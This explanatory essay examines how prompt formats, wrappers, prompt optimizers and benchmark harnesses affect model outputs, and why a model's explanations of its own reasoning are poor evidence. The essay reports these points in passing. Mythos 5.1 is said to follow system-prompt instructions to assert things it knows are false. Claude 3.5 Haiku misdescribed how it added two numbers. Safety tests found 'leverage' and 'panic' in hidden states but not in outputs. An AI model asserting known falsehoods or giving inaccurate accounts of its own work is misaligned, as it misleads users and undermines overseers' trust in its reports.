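Asking for a format can reduce accuracy more than enforcing it through constrained decoding, even though constrained decoding overrides the model's own probabilities. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately on math, science and logic problems. In six models with downloadable weights, the request for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) even finds that enforcement helps when the prompt asks for exactly the format that the software enforces.

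Asking for a format can also make prose worse. Lee and colleagues asked models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and had another model judge the result. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 51.5 to 37.8. In case the judge disliked the markup itself, the researchers also had the prose judged with the markup removed. The score was still 10.1 points lower than when the model wasn't asked for LaTeX. When the model wrote freely and then converted its text to LaTeX in a second call, the prose score fell by only 2.5 points.

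Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format is costly only when the task already takes most of a model's ability. The study used hard math problems and compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a detailed JSON form. A control prompt asked for the same content as the form, in prose. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
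| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku and Sonnet performed about equally well without the form, so ability on the task can't by itself explain why only Haiku got worse with it. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that hit the length limit because filling in the form used many tokens. This also helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who used different forms, found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini's loss is better evidence for the argument because it remained when the length limit was four times as high.

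When the models reasoned freely before filling in the form, Haiku scored 82 percent and GPT-4o-mini 57 percent. Much of the drop in scores therefore came from reasoning and formatting at the same time.

### The answer before or after the reasons

The order of the fields in a form can matter as much as the format. If "answer" comes before "reasons", an autoregressive model has to write the answer first, and the reasons can only justify it. In *Thinking Out of Order*, this order reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by as much as 67 percent. Prompts can cause the same problem by accident. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a template that made a model reason in stages worked well alone, but less well inside a longer production prompt that included an instruction to state the conclusion first.

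Models often don't follow an instruction to answer without reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer to school math problems. Even when the prompt forbade showing work "under any circumstances", a third of the answers ran past 16 tokens, and long answers often contained reasoning. To get direct answers, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

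The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on competition math by 2.7 points compared with its answers when asked for the result alone, and by 16.0 points compared with the forced answers. When asked for only the result, the model had still written long answers to 79 percent of the questions.

Ariel and colleagues then reworded the one sentence that asked for the answer. Some wordings led the models to reason spontaneously in a larger share of responses. In all the models where this share varied substantially, accuracy rose with it, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat. A model can therefore seem sensitive to wording simply because some wordings lead it to write out its reasoning more often.

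Models that reason before the visible answer largely avoid the problem, even if the wrapper requires the conclusion first. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling such models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and made responses take 20 to 80 percent longer.

### Prompts that write other prompts

Wording affects results in ways that are hard to predict, so developers use models to rewrite prompts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes an agent based on a study of 132,000 prompt variants. The best prompts used the technical terms of the field and gave explicit instructions, and their results varied least. The agent rewrites a user's prompt to add these features. In code generation, it reduced the variation in performance by up to 40.7 percent.

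That agent applies fixed advice. An optimizer instead tests each new version. *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, works roughly as follows:

1. Score a starting prompt on a set of example tasks and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favoring those that are the best so far on at least one task.
3. Run it on a few tasks and collect the outputs, with written feedback on what went wrong.
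4. Give the prompt, the outputs and the feedback to a language model, which writes a new version.
5. If the new version does better on those few tasks, score it on the whole set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

Step 2 keeps prompts that score best on one kind of text, even if their average is lower. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 on letters and 0.2 on reports, and another scores 0.6 on both. The first has the lower average but may contain a good rule about letters. A third prompt that scores 0.5 on both isn't the best on either, so the optimizer stops building on it.

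The feedback in step 3 contains much more information than a score. *Object Aligner* (2026) gives an example in which a model's output scored 0.77 out of 1. The feedback listed five corrections and how much each would raise the score. Changing the year from 2026 to 2025, for example, would add 0.062. A model that reads this can write a rule about years, which it couldn't do from the score alone.

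Across six tasks, GEPA scored on average 6 percent higher than a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and it used up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. It also beat the leading earlier prompt optimizer by more than 10 percent. It still has to run the tasks many times and needs a way to score the outputs. For an essay about a main street, the scorer would probably be another language model, and GEPA might only find prompts that raise that model's scores without improving the essay.

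A prompt optimized for one model also may not suit another. Eliav found that the same change of placement helped two models and hurt two others, so an optimizer run on one model could choose a placement that hurts another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples of how to use a tool helped older Claude models but restrict newer ones to a narrow range of approaches.

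"Meta-prompting" also refers to a prompt that coordinates other model calls. In a 2024 system by Suzgun and Kalai, one call, the conductor, divided a task into parts, wrote instructions for further calls acting as different experts, and combined their answers. Each expert call received only what the conductor passed on, so the experts' paragraphs could fit together poorly, as in skeleton-of-thought, unless the conductor connected them.

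### One question under three prompts

The question about the main street shows what each kind of prompt controls. The answers below are invented to illustrate typical differences.

Given only the question, a model might write, "Closing a main street to cars has both advantages and disadvantages. Advantages include cleaner air, more space for pedestrians and a livelier atmosphere." It would then give a matching list of disadvantages and say that the decision depends on local needs.

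Suppose the software adds a wrapper: "Answer in one short paragraph. Begin with a recommendation. Ask at most one question." The answer might become: "Yes, as a trial, if delivery vans can still get in early. Cafés would probably gain more than shops that sell heavy goods. How do most weekend shoppers get there now?"

For the third version, a model first rewrites the question: "Advise a town council in 60 words whether to close its main street to cars on weekends. Recommend one option, state the strongest objection and answer it." The result might be: "The council should close the street for a one-year trial. The strongest objection is that disabled residents need to reach the shops by car. Permits would let them drive in, and the council could review the number of permits after six months."

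| Feature of the paragraph | Bare question | With the wrapper | With the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Model's habit | Wrapper | Rewritten prompt |
| List or prose | Model's habit | Wrapper | Mostly the length limit |
| First sentence | Model's habit | Wrapper requires a recommendation | Model, influenced by the order of the requests |
| Audience | Unspecified | Unspecified | Rewritten prompt |
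| Whether an objection appears | Model | Model | Rewritten prompt |
| Which objection, and which recommendation | Model | Model | Model |

The third paragraph looks the most carefully planned because its objection leads to its reply. But the rewritten prompt had already fixed that structure, much as an outline would, so the answering model only had to choose the objection and the recommendation. The rewriting also added an assumption about a council, which the user never mentioned. If the user is a shopkeeper who wants to know what to expect, the better-organized answer is less useful.

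### Whether prompting matters less as models improve

Anthropic removed more than 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt contained rules, such as a default against writing comments in code, that sometimes conflicted with what the user wanted. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code.

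This is good evidence that newer models need fewer detailed rules to write working programs. It is weaker evidence about style, because coding evaluations mostly check whether a program works. The new sentence is also still an instruction about style, but it leaves the model to work out the details from the surrounding code, which older models did badly.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts: a minimal one, one that described an expert instructor with a detailed method, and one that demanded only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. A better prompt could hardly have raised scores this high, but a worse one could have lowered them substantially, and none did. The smallest model was almost as stable, at 56.7, 57.9 and 56.6 percent, so the stability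 may come from reasoning before the answer rather than from greater ability.

Studies reach different conclusions about how model size affects prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that sensitivity falls with model size, instruction tuning and examples in the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that sensitivity does not disappear with scale. These findings are compatible, but sensitivity doesn't always fall with size. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which used questions about images, format changes affected the larger of two Qwen models less than the smaller one, but affected the larger of two Gemma models more.

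Sensitivity to format can also show up on hard tasks when it doesn't on easy ones. Fan found that the JSON form lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition math from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

The claim that prompting matters less is therefore most convincing for incidental wording and for whether an answer is correct, and much weaker for the form of the text. The large models that cut their answers by 60 percent on request were more responsive to the prompt than the small ones because they were better at following it. As models get better at following instructions, a sentence in the wrapper can have more effect on a paragraph.

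Developers still rely on system prompts to change how models respond. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt of its chat product largely fixed the problem. A model's responsiveness to its system prompt can also do harm if the prompt is bad. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

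## How to tell the model's contribution from the software's

When an essay's first sentence states the conclusion of its last paragraph, a reader may infer that the model chose the conclusion from the start. In the main street example, a rewritten prompt was enough to create that impression. Software can also create it after the model has finished writing, so a reader can't tell from the text alone what the model computed or when.

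### What can make text look planned

The table lists things that a reader usually can't see, with the record that would reveal each one:

| What happens out of sight | What the reader may wrongly infer | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in hidden text before it answers | It had the ending in its hidden states at the first word | All the tokens the model generated |
| Software shows a summary of the reasoning | The model went straight to its answer | The original reasoning |
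| Software generates several drafts and shows one | The model reliably writes endings that match its openings | The rejected drafts |
| A later call rewrites the introduction | The model prepared for the conclusion in its first sentence | The history of edits |
| Software holds text back and shows it all at once | The model composed the paragraph as a whole | The time at which the model produced each token |

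When a model's reasoning is hidden, the model may have chosen the ending early, but in a written plan that the reader never saw. A summary of the reasoning can leave out a change of answer. For example, a short summary of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the Python question could have omitted its first answer.

Choosing among drafts can have a large effect on what readers see, even though the model writes exactly as it did before. Suppose that the last sentence of a model's essay returns to the image in the first sentence 10 percent of the time, by chance. If the software generates eight drafts and selects one with this feature whenever there is one, readers will see it in 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, of essays.

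### Why asking the model does not settle it

The obvious shortcut is to ask the model how it wrote the text. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku after it correctly gave 95 for 36 + 59. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

The attribution graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they gave 95. The model's explanation was right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but it described carrying a 1, whereas the graph showed a rough estimate.

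The last-digit feature seems to be a real part of how the model adds, because it also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do them through weight adjustments that reduced its errors, so its explanation need not match its method.

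Later work suggests that some reports are more reliable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that models can report and reason with a small set of internal representations, but do much more processing that they can't report. When researchers replaced the representation of one sport with another in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states, the model named the new sport. Its report therefore depended on the state it was supposed to describe, which doesn't seem to have been true of the explanation of the sum.

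This distinction may explain why a model can describe one part of its calculation correctly and another part incorrectly. The Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 as Opus 4.5 worked through a longer calculation, so the model might correctly report that it reached 21 first but be unable to report how it added 4 and 17. It is uncertain whether 3.5 Haiku is also unable to report the features it uses for addition, because the lens experiments used later Claude models.

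A model's answer may leave out a state that the model could report. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" when the model's output didn't mention them. The same paper describes training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior then improved in conversations without interruptions, although the researchers hadn't trained that behavior directly. When they removed the representations that this training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. So what a model is ready to report can influence what it does, but a report that developers have trained is poor evidence of how the model worked before that training.

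A model can often describe its wrapper prompt, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, because the prompt is in its input. But if the software discarded seven drafts of an essay and kept the eighth, only the eighth is in the input when someone later asks the model about the essay. The model has no information about the other seven unless the software adds it to the input.

### Removing one component at a time

A more reliable method is to change the software and see what happens to the text:

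1. Define the feature to explain, such as "the first sentence summarizes the answer", before looking at the outputs.
2. Record the full input to every model call, including the system prompt, stored memory, earlier turns and retrieved documents. Record any processing of the output as well.
3. Fix the model version, the temperature, the length limit and the amount of reasoning.
4. Remove one component and leave everything else unchanged.
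5. Generate many outputs with and without it, alternating between the two so that a change in the service affects both equally.
6. Shuffle the outputs and have someone score them without knowing which condition each came from.

Removing one component can unintentionally change others. If a tester removes the description of a search tool, the retrieved documents disappear too. Deleting a long system prompt also shortens the input and moves the text after it to earlier positions, so a useful control is to replace the prompt with neutral text of about the same length.

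Here is an invented example. A company's chat product tends to open its answers with a summary, and a tester wants to know whether the wrapper prompt is responsible. The tester collects 50 outputs with the wrapper and 50 without it. With the wrapper, 41 open with a summary, and without it, 12 do. The difference is

0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58

and its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.081

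A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 0.42 to 0.74. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. With only ten outputs in each condition, counts of 8 and 2 would give a similar difference but an interval from 0.25 to 0.95.

The calculation treats the outputs as independent. If all 50 are answers to the same question, the result applies only to that question. If there are ten answers to each of five questions, the interval is probably too narrow, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Using greedy decoding on a single question would be worse still, since the tester would be counting one output 50 times.

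Some of the answers would have opened with a summary even without the wrapper. If the wrapper never discourages summaries, this is true of about 12 of the 41, but we can't tell which ones from the text.

The tester may next want to know which part of the wrapper matters. Suppose it contains both an instruction to lead with the main point and a sample answer that opens with a summary. Removing only the instruction leaves 40 summaries, and removing only the sample leaves 39. Both may still matter, because either one may be enough by itself. Gemma 3 27B's two sources for a rhyme were redundant in the same way. When single removals have little effect, the tester should also remove components in pairs.

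### Election answers on two interfaces

A dispute in November 2026 concerned whether testers had used the same software as the public. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), in a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14 percent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

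A program that uses a developer interface sends its own text to the model, so the input can lack the system prompt and other material that the public website adds. Anthropic's objection is therefore reasonable in principle. But if the results on the website were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain much of the error rate.

How conclusive the reply is depends on the number of questions. Suppose testers put 100 questions to each interface and found 33 percent of answers wrong on one and 25 percent on the other. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −4.5 to 20.5 points. Safeguards that prevent more than half of the errors could therefore produce results that might look comparable.

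To separate the model's contribution from the software's, testers could ask both interfaces the same questions on the same days and have people score the answers without knowing which interface produced them. If the website did better, the testers could then add its components to the developer interface one at a time, starting with the system prompt and web search. For advice to voters, the website's error rate matters most, whatever causes it. The developer interface's error rate matters for people who use Claude through other companies' products.

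### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and tests models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in the adapted harness and 70.3 percent in the standard one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 100 percent score.

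The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses *compaction*, which shortens the record of a long conversation. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

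The harness can also change which model comes first. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent in that harness and 97.5 percent in the adapted one.

ARC Prize's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, show why it matters to hold other settings fixed. The most widely quoted scores were 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but the first came from the "max" setting for reasoning effort and the second from "high". Here are the scores, in percent, at matching settings:

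| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The gap between the two harnesses was about 36 points at the highest effort and 80 at low effort, so the harness's contribution depends on the effort level. Effort greatly affected the results in the standard harness but made little difference in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, it put more of its work into the notes, which the harness kept.

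The comparison also doesn't show how much each of the adapted harness's two features contributed, because ARC Prize switched them on together. OpenAI had done the same with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. Testers would have to run the model with each feature alone to find out which matters more.

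Both the model and the harness contributed to the score, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness gave the model access to its own earlier reasoning, but the model still had to find the rules and choose the moves. The model matters in the standard harness too, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

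According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that every benchmark tests the technical setup as well as the model, while ARC Prize defended a standardized setup as the fair way to compare companies. Both points are sound. The standard harness is also software, and its rule of discarding hidden reasoning affects the score, so neither the standard score of 70.3 percent nor the adapted score of 100 percent measures the model alone. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapted score better shows what a customer can get from the model with OpenAI's own features.

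### Where comparisons of outputs stop

GPT-6 Astra did much of its planning for these games in writing, so a high score doesn't by itself show latent planning, even though the games require a player to think several moves ahead. In one game, its notes listed three changes to the lengths of two mechanisms, in the order it would make them. The gap between the harnesses shows that the model played better when it could keep more of its earlier work, but not whether its hidden states already represented the third change while it was writing the first.

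The invented test of summaries has the same limit. A model could produce 41 summaries with the wrapper and 12 without it whether it chose its conclusion before the first word or wrote a plausible summary and then made the rest of the answer fit. Removing the wrapper changes the input in either case, and the counts show only that the input made a difference.

Only patching or steering the hidden states could distinguish these models. Outsiders can do this with open models such as Gemma and Qwen. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they can compare harnesses and prompts, but only OpenAI can patch or steer its hidden states.
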